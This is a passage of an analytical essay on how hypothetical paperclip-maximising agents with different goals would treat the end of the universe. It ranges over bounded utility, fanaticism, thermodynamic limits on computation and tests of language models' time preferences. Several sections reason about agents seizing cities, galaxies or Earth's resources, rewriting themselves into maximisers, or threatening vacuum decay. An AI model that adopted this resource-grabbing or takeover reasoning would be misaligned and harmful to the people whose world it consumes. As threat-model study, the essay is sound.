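where N is the number of paperclips ever made and N0 sets the scale. The utility is 0.63 at N0, 0.99995 at 10 N0, and only about 2 × 10^−22 short of 1 at 50 N0.

Let N0 be a trillion, and suppose the agent makes a trillion paperclips a year. If the universe ended before the agent started, the agent would lose everything it could have had. If the universe ended 50 years after the agent started, it would lose at most 2 × 10^−22 of that, even if it could otherwise have continued for 10^100 years. So with the same goal, how much the agent loses depends on when the universe ends.

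However, "almost nothing" means little without a comparison. A person who has enough of one thing can turn to others, but this agent wants only paperclips. Once it has 50 trillion, the remaining 2 × 10^−22 is all it has left to work for.

### Why a satisfied agent might still take everything

In an online discussion about whether AIs would want to turn off the stars, one participant gave a sandwich as a counterexample. They had wanted one earlier that evening, and the efficient way to get it was to visit a sandwich shop, not to harness the sun. Someone replied that an AI could never be absolutely certain of its sandwich. The sandwich might be fake, someone might steal it, or it might go bad and need replacing. Seizing the universe would make the AI very slightly more certain, so if that had no drawback for its goal, the AI would have a reason to do it even if its utility had a ceiling.

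The gain from extra certainty can be much larger than the formula suggests. Suppose the agent with 50 trillion paperclips thinks there is one chance in 10^15 that its counters never worked and it has made none. In that case, making another 50 trillion and checking them with better counters would be worth almost 1. The expected gain from making them is about 10^−15, five million times the 2 × 10^−22 it could still gain if the counters are right. The agent would work mainly to guard against the very unlikely case that it had failed, and an early end of the universe would prevent it from doing so.

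Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a human version of this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The historians of a utopia have good evidence that past generations lived well too, but can't rule out that someone faked the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are fake. If the value of the world has a ceiling, the second policy might be better, a result Beckstead and Thomas find strange. This is because a world with a terrible past is much further below that ceiling.

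The Errand agent has the same difficulty with its coffee. Suppose it delivers a cup at 11:50 and is 99.9999% sure that the cup contains coffee and is in the right room. No number of checks would reduce its doubt to zero, so until noon another check has some value, because the agent could still replace the cup. After noon, a check is useful only if the agent can act on the result, so if it is certain that the past cannot change, it has no reason to keep checking.

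But one participant in the sandwich discussion worried that an AI might keep running past its deadline and take over the universe to investigate basic physics, hoping to travel back in time and finish its task. Suppose the Errand agent put the chance of success at one in 10^30. Since there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coffee never arrived, the project would have an expected value of 10^−36. Nothing else the agent could do would have any value, so it might want the universe to last as long as possible.

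This argument assumes that the takeover can't harm the goal. At 11:50, an attempt to seize the city might lead someone to cut off the power or knock over the cup. If the chance of that were more than one in a million, the agent would do better to leave everything alone, since the takeover could remove only a one-in-a-million doubt. Time travel has the same problem. The coffee almost certainly arrived, so the project would not be worthwhile if an accident that undid the delivery were even a millionth as likely as a successful repair. A superintelligence without rivals could reduce such risks, so the argument is more convincing for very powerful agents.

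Designers could also penalize effort. Suppose the agent that makes a trillion paperclips a year loses 10^−20 of utility for each year it operates. If it trusts its counters, it will stop after 46 years, when another year's paperclips would be worth less than the penalty. If it doubts them, it will continue until it has reduced those doubts to a similar level. The penalty has to be part of what the agent ultimately wants. If the agent saves energy only because it could use it for something else, it will have no reason to save it once there is nothing else to do. The penalty also has to cover any machines the agent builds, or the agent could shut down and leave another machine to carry on.

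Another approach is to have the agent stop at "good enough", which decision theorists call satisficing. Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent whose utility equals its number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It meets that target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser with a ceiling on its utility, by contrast, might keep recounting its paperclips.

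The target determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will choose. Buying a box of ten paperclips and turning the solar system into paperclips both meet a target of ten paperclips. Armstrong's title refers to the further worry that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily meet its target by becoming a maximiser. Telling the satisficer to maximise the probability of having at least ten paperclips would bring back the agent that never stops checking.

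*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an introduction to a research project, considers agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. If the target is ten paperclips, converting the solar system into paperclips would overshoot it. But a 1 in 10^39 chance of making 10^40 paperclips also has an expected value of ten, so the design needs another rule to exclude such gambles. A satisficer that actually stopped after meeting its target would not care whether the universe later ended.

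### Betting everything on escape

The Total agent's utility has no ceiling. Suppose it can either make 10^40 paperclips for certain before the heat death, or use all its resources on an attempt to outlive the universe. The attempt has one chance in 10^30 of succeeding, and success would allow 10^80 paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is 10^40 for the safe option and 10^50 for the attempt, so the agent makes the attempt and almost certainly ends up with nothing. The agent with a ceiling and a scale of a trillion would choose the safe option, because it gives a utility of practically 1, while the attempt gives an expected utility of only 10^−30.

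Turchin compares such an attempt to Pascal's wager and notes that any world beyond the end might itself be finite. This would weaken an argument that relied on immortality, but the Total agent's gamble requires only a prize large enough to make up for the low probability.

Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, identify the premises that give the far future so much weight in ethics. These are that value counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs, that it can be added up, and that risky options should be judged by their expected value. The Total agent treats paperclips this way, while the Discounting agent drops the equal weighting and an agent with a ceiling is cautious about risk.

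Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to gamble like the Total agent. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

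In their terms, a theory is "reckless" if it recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something sufficiently large, and "timid" if it sometimes refuses a slight increase in risk however large the prize becomes. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has a ceiling and reckless if it does not, so the Total agent is reckless.

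Timidity can lead to extreme caution. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring someone very close to the ceiling. They can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery, and the other gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. A timid theory can prefer the first toss because of that extra second.

Timid agents can also be influenced by events they can't affect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy already contains 100 N0 paperclips, and otherwise it contains none. Our agent with a ceiling can build one of two factories. The first will work only if the galaxy contains the paperclips. The second will work only if the galaxy contains none, and even then with just a one-in-a-trillion chance. The agent will choose the second factory even if the first would make a trillion times as many paperclips,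 because it has almost nothing left to gain if the galaxy already contains 100 N0.

Recklessness has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The Total agent would give up its winnings for another try, however much it had won. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories have similar problems even if they don't use expected utility.

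They also show that, given a few weak assumptions, a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. It already prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff to the guaranteed one, and an infinite payoff would be better still. If the Total agent thought it could make paperclips forever by escaping the end of the universe, it would give up on escape only if it were completely certain that escape was impossible.

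*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for accepting such gambles. In its example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which will certainly save a life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter expected in the far future. Such computing might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson defends choosing the research even if the chance that the donation makes the difference is one in 10^100. He concedes that the physics probably won't work, but his argument only requires that it might.

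Wilkinson distrusts the feeling that this is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as one in a million. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism, his name for this kind of view, must let their choices depend on remote events, including some in ancient Egypt. They may also refuse to prefer an option even when they know they would prefer it whatever else they learned.

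Russell (2021) examines this last argument, along with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places and times, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends his reasoning about remote events against later objections from Russell and others. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney recommends a middle course to those who dislike fanaticism, in which preferences can be incomplete, so an agent may rank neither the gamble nor the safe option above the other.

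This debate is about which options are better, so we can't infer from it which utility function a superintelligence will have. An agent with a ceiling on its utility could follow every step of Wilkinson's argument and still keep the ceiling, for the same reason that the Total agent would refuse to give up paperclips.

### When the total is already infinite

In the simplest version of the standard model of cosmology, space is infinite. If it is much the same everywhere, it presumably contains infinitely many paperclips. For an agent that counts all of them, adding or losing 10^40 doesn't change the total. Bostrom raised this problem in a 2011 paper, *Infinite Ethics*. If the universe already contains infinite value, theories that simply add up value imply that no finite change makes the world better or worse.

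An agent like this could care about every paperclip that exists and still be indifferent to the end of our part of the universe. This indifference wouldn't be specific to the end, because the agent would be just as indifferent to a fire in its factory and would have no reason to make another paperclip. If infinitely many paperclips had already been made, even the end of the whole universe wouldn't change the total.

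A ceiling on utility helps if the agent isn't certain that the total is infinite. If the total is infinite, the agent's utility is 1 whatever it does, so only the chance of a finite total affects its choices. Similarly, an agent that is 99% sure of nihilism bases its choices on the remaining 1%. The Total agent can't choose this way, because any chance of an infinite total makes the expected utility of every act infinite.

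One repair is to count only the difference the agent makes, which is normally finite. *On infinite ethics*, an online essay, warns that this difference might be infinite. New physics might allow the agent to affect infinitely many people, or the agent might influence them "acausally". For example, an infinite universe could contain infinitely many copies of the agent, all making the same choice. Whether each copy made one paperclip or two, the total added would be infinite, so the original problem would return.

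Other repairs take into account where things are. One applies the overtaking criterion to space instead of time, comparing how many paperclips each plan puts inside a growing sphere. If two plans are otherwise identical, an extra paperclip puts one ahead in every sphere large enough to contain it, so finite losses matter again. But moving infinitely many paperclips closer to the centre can also count as an improvement, even though it adds none. *Aggregation in an Infinite, Relativistic Universe* adds that relativity causes trouble for such methods. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and about which events happen at the same time, so they may not agree on what is inside the sphere.

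The agent could also use a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, so that every paperclip adds to the total. But some comparisons would depend on an arbitrary choice, such as comparing two factories whose totals keep overtaking each other. Discounting distant paperclips can also make the sum finite, but then the agent no longer values all paperclips equally.

### What "paperclips" leaves out

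A description of an agent's goal should state which quantity the agent counts, and when. The usual mistake is to say only that it wants "paperclips". A paperclip maximiser that counts paperclips ever made may have finished its work long before the heat death, and so not mind the end. If it counts those in existence, it will mind a great deal, because the decay of matter will destroy every one of them.

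The same gap appears in Tegmark's list of quantities that an AI could probably define rigorously. The list includes the fraction of matter in the form of a particular organism, the universe's capacity for computing and the amount of consciousness in it. But "the amount of consciousness" could mean the amount at the end, the largest amount at any one time or the sum over all of history. An agent maximizing the sum might ration its energy to keep a few minds going for trillions of years, while one maximizing the peak might use all its energy in a short time.

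An agent's early behaviour may not show which quantity it counts. If it starts with no paperclips and none rust in the first year, the number it has made will equal the number in existence. A better test would be to give it one piece of wire and plenty of energy. If it counts all paperclips ever made, it will bend the wire into a paperclip, melt it down and start again for as long as the energy lasts. If it counts those in existence each year, it will make one paperclip and guard it. The Final-state agent will also guard the wire, but needn't bend it until the last moment.

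## When the end of the universe matters as a means

An agent could regard the end of the universe as the worst event in history and still give it no weight in anything it does. Suppose the end will cost the agent c units of utility, whatever it chooses. If two acts would otherwise be worth 5 and 3, they are now worth 5 − c and 3 − c. The better act leads by 2 whether c is 10 or 10^60, because the loss cancels:

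(EU(a) − c) − (EU(b) − c) = EU(a) − EU(b)

An agent in this position behaves exactly like one that doesn't care.

The loss cancels only if no act changes it at all. If c is 10^60 and some act lowers the probability of the end by 10^−50, that act gains 10^10, far more than the difference of 2. If c is 100, the same act gains 10^−48, and the agent can ignore it. Whether the end affects a decision therefore depends on how much expected utility the agent could gain by doing something about it.

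An agent that can't prevent the end of the universe can still plan around when it will happen, as a farmer plans around winter. How much the agent could gain by planning around the end or trying to change it depends on physics: how much work it can get out of its resources, how much matter it can reach, and whether it can change the end at all.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Whatever its goal, a superintelligence has to compute, and computing uses energy. Landauer's limit, which takes its name from the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

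E = kT ln 2

T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 or 1, into one known state, so the memory becomes more orderly. Total disorder can't fall, so disorder must increase elsewhere. If erasing the bit does this by releasing heat, it takes less energy in cold surroundings than in warm ones. The limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature and about a hundredth of that at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of today's cosmic background radiation.

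A computer can avoid most erasures by using only operations that it could run backwards. But Sandberg and colleagues argue that even the most advanced civilization would have to erase some bits to correct errors and prepare fresh memory. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so a joule will be enough to erase more bits later. If dark energy is constant, it produces faint radiation that stops the cooling at about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. That is 10^30 times colder than today, which explains the gain of 10^30 from a trillion-year wait.

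A working civilization wouldn't get the whole factor of 10^30, because its own waste heat would keep it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization as large as a supercluster of galaxies, running on a single watt, would stay at about 3 × 10^−11 kelvin. Close to the minimum temperature, it would need 100 quadrillion years to shed the heat from each erased bit. The design they call more realistic runs at 10^−8 kelvin, because below that temperature errors come mainly from quantum effects that cold doesn't reduce. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, when the gain compared with today's background temperature will be a factor of about 270 million.

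### The case against waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject even this smaller gain as a reason to wait now. They point out that the disorder from erased bits can go into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be, not only into the background radiation. For example, a heat engine running between a tank of hot water and a tank of cold water can power the erasures and put the disorder into the colder tank, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much more disordered the tanks can become, not on the temperature of the background radiation.

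Sandberg and colleagues had noted that a civilization could erase information by using up something other than energy, but they expected that creating a store of it would take work unless the civilization found one that nature had left untapped. The reply is, in effect, that today's universe is full of such untapped stores.

A reason to wait does survive, but it applies much later. Suppose a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. It has one store of matter at a uniform temperature and a sky that keeps getting colder. If the store is at temperature T_R and the sky at T, the number of bits it can erase is

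N = C / (k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is the store's heat capacity. If the sky is half as warm as the store, the part in brackets is 0.31. If the civilization waits until the sky is 2,000 times colder than the store, it is about 1,991, roughly 6,500 times as much. Using each small difference as soon as it opens yields almost nothing, because the yield depends on the square of the difference.

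Even then, the civilization could put off waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in an insulated box and using it as a second store. It could repeat this as long as it had matter to build more boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the background radiation is another reason to seize matter early, including matter with no usable energy left.

Both arguments rest on simple models, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a limited supply of photons within reach could undermine both the original claim and their reply. But their main objection relies only on ordinary thermodynamics and temperature differences that astronomers can already see. The choice between using a resource now and having 10^30 times as much in a trillion years is a good test of patience, but probably no civilization faces it today.

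The rebuttal also applies to an agent that wants to move matter around and is limited mainly by friction. The Total agent would therefore gain nothing by sleeping now and would have good reason to start collecting galaxies.

### Endless thought on finite energy

Dyson argued that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that protons never decay, that the laws of physics never change, and that a mind depends on its structure, so a copy in a colder body would have the same thoughts more slowly. Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that, under these assumptions, halving the body's temperature halves the speed of thought and cuts power consumption to a quarter, so each thought uses half as much energy.

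The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. As a mind cools, the maximum rate at which it can radiate heat falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its power consumption does. Below a certain temperature, it can't think continuously without warming up. Dyson's solution was for the mind to think for a while, then hibernate while its radiators shed the built-up heat.

Suppose the mind's temperature falls in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the age of the universe, and the fraction of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. Its total experience then grows as t^0.2, without limit, while the total energy it uses approaches a fixed amount. In each period over which the universe becomes 100,000 times older, the mind has ten times as much experience as in the period before and uses a tenth as much energy. The scheme also works with any other number greater than 1/3 and at most 1/2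 in place of 0.4.

Krauss and Starkman published their objections in 2000. If dark energy is constant, the mind can't cool below the minimum temperature, so each thought uses at least a certain amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Hibernation also requires an alarm clock, which uses energy. Any clock made from a finite number of particles will eventually break, and nobody will be awake to repair it. Finally, a finite machine has a finite number of states. If it never erased anything, it would end up reshuffling the same data, which Krauss and Starkman say might be nirvana but decline to call life.

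Dyson was delighted with the paper. In NASA's *Life in the Universe*, which announced a talk he gave, he wrote that it is much better to be contradicted than ignored. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he later replied that his main argument still holds if the mind works like an analog computer, with continuously varying quantities, instead of a digital one. This may answer the objection about a finite number of states, but it doesn't remove the minimum temperature. *The Beginning and the End* also cites Dyson as saying that his scheme fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If dark energy is fading, that would help the scheme, but it would still need a reliable alarm clock.

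A finite future could still be very long. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the energy within reach could support life like ours for more than 10^50 years, if nothing else ended it first. Whether thought can go on forever is crucial for an agent that wants to think forever, but the Final-state agent could let its last mind shut down as long as the paperclips were safe.

### What delay costs

The longer an agent waits, the fewer galaxies it can reach. If dark energy stays constant, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry every distant galaxy away faster than any probe could follow. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in a little over two trillion years, even the most energetic light from outside our local supercluster will be too stretched to detect.

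Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, as Turchin summarises it, argues that delaying the exploration of the universe loses whatever good the matter and energy of stars could have supported, because stars become permanently inaccessible every day.

Haste can be a mistake for the Total agent, even though this seems to give it a reason to hurry. Suppose that each year of delay loses a billionth of everything the agent could achieve. Reducing the risk of total failure by one percentage point would then be worth ten million years of delay. Sandberg and colleagues likewise argue that the more valuable the far future is, the more important it is to reduce risks early. An agent with the whole universe at stake might therefore spend its first centuries on backups and careful testing, with no visible sign of interest in the stars.

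An agent could also fetch matter before it moved out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate how much a civilization expanding at almost the speed of light could bring back to its own supercluster. The journey would use up all but 7.7% of the mass it reached, but what arrived would still be about 2,700 times the mass of the supercluster. If the civilization couldn't use thin gas and dark matter as fuel, it would bring back at most about a hundredth as much.

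### Seven ways to deal with the end

Turchin sorts the proposals for surviving the end of the universe into seven families.

| Family | An example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Use the destruction itself | Run computers on the energy of the final collapse | A collapse of a very particular kind |
| Go to a parallel world | Send data to another universe | Other universes and a route to them |
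| Prevent the end | Move huge masses to change the curvature of space | Control of matter on a cosmic scale |
| Survive the end | Create a new universe and send information into it | A message that survives the passage |
| Manipulate time | Send a tiny probe back to the early universe | Time travel |
| Dissolve the problem | Accept the end and celebrate it | A change in the agent's attitude |
| Find a solution indirectly | Give the problem to a superintelligent AI | The existence of a solution |

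Nobody knows whether any of the physical escape routes is possible. Turchin thinks that finding so many ideas this early gives grounds for cautious optimism. But the number of ideas is encouraging only if each has some independent chance of working. If escape is physically impossible, they will all fail. Turchin also notes that the best ideas can go out of date quickly. The best known was Tipler's plan to run endless computations on the energy of a collapsing universe, and within about 20 years measurements had contradicted several of its predictions.

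Sandberg and colleagues doubt that anyone could change dark energy. Any change would start in one place and spread no faster than light. Since dark energy makes up most of the energy in the universe, even a small change might release enough energy to be as destructive as vacuum decay.

Accepting the end is the only proposal that needs no new physics, and it resembles the serenity that people imagine in a superintelligence. But it would be useless to the Total agent because it would produce no extra paperclips. The agent would do better to postpone the end. Turchin suggests, for example, that controlling dark energy might turn a Big Rip in 20 billion years into a heat death, which would give the agent perhaps 100 trillion more years to find a way to postpone the end again.

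An agent might even want the universe to end sooner. No paperclip could survive until a heat death, so the Final-state agent would expect to end up with none. If its goal counted the moment before destruction as the final state, it might prefer to trigger vacuum decay while its paperclips still existed. Turchin also imagines someone building a device that could trigger vacuum decay and using it to blackmail everyone else. An agent that didn't care about the future could make that threat very convincingly, and the Total agent would give up a great deal to stop it.

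### Choosing before the physics is known

Turchin thinks a civilization has to decide before it colonises space whether to make the most of the universe or spend most of its resources trying to outlast it. The choice is hard to postpone because probes travelling at nearly the speed of light would be difficult to reprogram later.

Choosing well requires knowing how the universe will end. Turchin says a superintelligence might work this out within a few thousand years, using existing data or instruments it could build quickly. Or it might need a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy, or billions of years to observe small changes in dark energy. Meanwhile, the region it could reach would shrink. As the end approached, the superintelligence would become more certain about it but have less time to prepare. The larger experiments might also set off vacuum decay.

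How long the agent should wait depends on how much it could gain. Suppose the Total agent would lose 10% of its paperclips by waiting for the answer, but might find a way to double the remainder. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of finding one is above about 11%, since 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1. If escape would multiply the remainder by a million, a chance of about one in nine million would be enough.

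The problem is easier for an agent that already knows what it wants. Humanity might need to settle its values before launching any probes, but the Total agent could launch them immediately with instructions for each possible ending. The probes could gather matter while the research continued, since matter would be useful whatever the research found. The agent would have to choose between plans only when one began to use up resources the other needed.

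A commenter in the forum thread *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy?* gives a related reason not to sleep. A future AI might need the results of its computations early so that it could control the fate of the universe. Current evidence doesn't support the commenter's view that a Big Rip in about 20 billion years is now the more plausible ending. But the argument about timing works for any early end, since an agent that planned to sleep for 270 billion years would never wake up if the universe collapsed in 20 billion.

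### Using what the agent doesn't care about

Gathering matter before deciding what to do with it is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different terminal values to want the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this into a general thesis in 2012.

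*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the argument into a mathematical model. The universe in the model consists of separate regions, and the agent can act in each of them. Some actions use up resources, while others produce more than they use. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and tries to maximise the sum, so it is a kind of Final-state agent. It is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same whatever happens there.

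Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to if they allow it to achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. The region adds the same utility to every plan, so that utility cancels when the agent compares plans, as an unavoidable loss does, and only the region's resources affect the choice. The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 5, but its resources would add more than 5 elsewhere, the agent will still take them.

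They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in a region that reads 0000, and is indifferent to another region that reads 1011. If it leaves the second region alone, it can destroy two of its own 0s and use the energy to change the other two, which gives it two 1s. If it destroys all of 1011 instead, it can change all four of its 0s. Even if someone living in the second region valued 1011, its loss would not affect the agent's utility.

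Tipler and others have argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful AI systems would leave humans alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful resources elsewhere would not protect the Earth unless stripping it also used up more resources than the agent gained. Sunlight alone brings about ten million joules a day to every square metre of land. Another argument is that AI systems would behave well because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, this is true only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

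The model assumes that the agent can foresee the results of everything it does and stands outside the universe it acts on, and it has no detailed account of rivals with similar power. The proof that the agent must take the resources also requires that they lead to a strictly better outcome. They don't improve the outcome for an Errand agent that has delivered its coffee and is certain of it. All its options are equally good, so it has no reason either to take the Earth apart or to leave it alone.

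### The first thousand years

Suppose each of the four agents starts today in its own copy of the universe, and those that expand do so in all directions at a constant speed. For simplicity, suppose also that each year they must put all their resources into either growth or making paperclips.

Growth of this kind outweighs a 1% discount rate for only about 300 years. The Discounting agent therefore invests in growth until then and makes paperclips afterwards. The Total agent and the Final-state agent don't discount, so they keep investing.

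| Agent | Year 100 | Year 1,000 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total agent | Expanding | Expanding | Makes paperclips once growth no longer pays |
| Final-state agent | Expanding | Expanding | Prepares its matter for the last moment |
| Discounting agent | Expanding | Making paperclips | Still plans about a century ahead |
| Errand agent | Idle since noon on the first day | Idle | Idle |

In year 100, an observer would see the same behaviour in three of the four universes, even though one of those agents cares only about the end and another ignores it. The Discounting agent would stand out by year 1,000. The Total and Final-state agents might be impossible to tell apart for billions of years, because both would be collecting matter, guarding it and trying to find out how the universe will end.

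The Errand agent is idle only because, in this example, it has no doubts about its coffee.

### Inaction and indifference

An agent that does nothing about the end of the universe may still care about it. It may have found that it can't change anything, it may have more urgent risks to deal with, or it may be waiting. In the scenario of Sandberg and colleagues, the civilizations with the greatest interest in the far future are nearly invisible today because they are asleep. They would still leave machines behind to guard their territory and stop newcomers from wasting its resources.

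Changing what the agent can do would be more informative. Suppose all four agents learned of a reliable way to delay the end by a billion years. The Total agent would give up as many paperclips as it expected to make in that time. The Discounting agent wouldn't give up a single paperclip unless the end was near. The Final-state agent would give up paperclips only if it expected to have more at the later end than at the original one. The Errand agent would care about the delay only if it affected its coffee errand.

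An agent with no interest in the end of the universe can still be harmful. The Discounting agent gives almost no weight to anything that will happen in ten thousand years, but it would take the steel in a city's bridges as readily as the Total agent would, because both want paperclips now.

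## What tests of existing AI systems show about their time preferences

Researchers have to infer a real AI system's goals from what it does, whereas the four example agents have theirs by definition. Most tests have been on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict text and then to give more useful answers. A language model might have no stable preferences at all, so researchers have to show that it has some before they can measure how much weight those preferences give to the future.

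### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected choices from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked the models to choose between two events at a time, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the two options, because some models favour one letter regardless of the option it labels.

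To turn the resulting percentages into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

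The fitted utilities predicted a model's other choices better as models got larger. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, made up less than 1% of the sampled cases for the largest models. On free-form questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested time preference by asking a model to choose between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that the model would value as much as the immediate $1,000. If that sum was $2,000 at a delay of two years, money two years away had half the weight of money now.

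A hyperbola closely matched the discount curve of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, but an exponential did not. As models got larger, a hyperbola generally fitted their curves better and an exponential fitted them worse. Since hyperbolas fall slowly at long delays, the researchers infer that such models place considerable weight on future value. That goes too far, because a hyperbola can first fall steeply, even to a tenth of its starting value within a month. The main analysis also leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so we can't learn from it how common a definite time preference is.

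### Valuing something as a means

The Total agent cares about the end of the universe only because of the paperclips it would lose. To test whether language models also value things for what they lead to, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. Suppose one starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starting states purely as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2.

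The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the formula doesn't fit just any set of answers.

But a model could pass this test without valuing anything as a means. If it liked hard work for its own sake, but somewhat less than promotion, its utilities might look much the same. One could tell the model that a colleague has already got the promotion and see whether it stops valuing hard work. The same method would work for the end of the universe, since the Total agent would stop caring about delaying the end if it learned that its factories could never run again.

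### More patient than people, on paper

Two comparisons with humans suggest that language models are unusually patient. *Artificial Finance* (2025) ranked seven models alongside people from 53 countries, and the models clustered at the patient end. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-question test that psychologists give to people. Each question offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and the answers are summarised as a hyperbolic discount rate, k, measured per day. Human control groups have a k of about 0.013, so a reward loses half its value when it is delayed by about 77 days. The models had values below 0.005, so the same loss takes a delay of more than 200 days.

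This is still very impatient compared with the earlier examples. The Discounting agent halves the weight it gives a paperclip for about every 70 years of delay.

In *Artificial Finance*, four of the seven models had yearly discount factors, or their equivalent, above 1, so they valued a reward more the longer they had to wait for it. At a factor of 1.01 a year, a paperclip in a thousand years would be worth about 21,000 paperclips today. *Artificial Finance* treats such factors as a sign of incoherent reasoning, which seems right.

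*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models choose a later reward more often when the extra payment rises and less often when the delay grows, as a model with any ordinary time preference should. Most of the models tested did not, including several that reason at length before they answer.

The effect of longer reasoning also varies between models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) more impatient, but made one with 8 billion surprisingly patient.

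### Telling a model to be patient

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues tried to change the time preferences of 12 models by giving them instructions or roles. Each model saw a list of choices between a smaller sum soon and 20 cents a few weeks later, and had to name the first question where it would choose to wait. The researchers used this answer to calculate a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. If a model followed instructions perfectly, its discount factor would differ by the full 0.33 between "be present-oriented" and "be future-oriented".

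Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. No model responded to being told that it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States. GPT-4o discounted more heavily, not less, when told to think of the future. Its answers were also so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare models of this kind to random number generators.

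This is hard to reconcile with the smooth curve that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o. But the questions were very different. Working through a list and returning a single number is harder than choosing between two sums of money, and leaves more room for confusion. Twenty cents is also too little for the answer to matter much to anyone.

Two of the other models, Grok-3 and Gemma, were the most consistent of all, giving the same answer in every trial. Consistency alone doesn't show that a model has firm time preferences, because a model that always wrote "4", whatever the question, would be just as consistent.

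*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by reporting two other scores alongside a model's patience. A reliability score measures how consistent the model's choices are, and a competency score measures how well it does a similar task with a single clear objective. The study tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Newer models generally did better on both scores, and nearly all the recent ones did well. The chaotic results therefore probably reflect weaker models and awkward questions more than language models in general.

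### Small changes of wording

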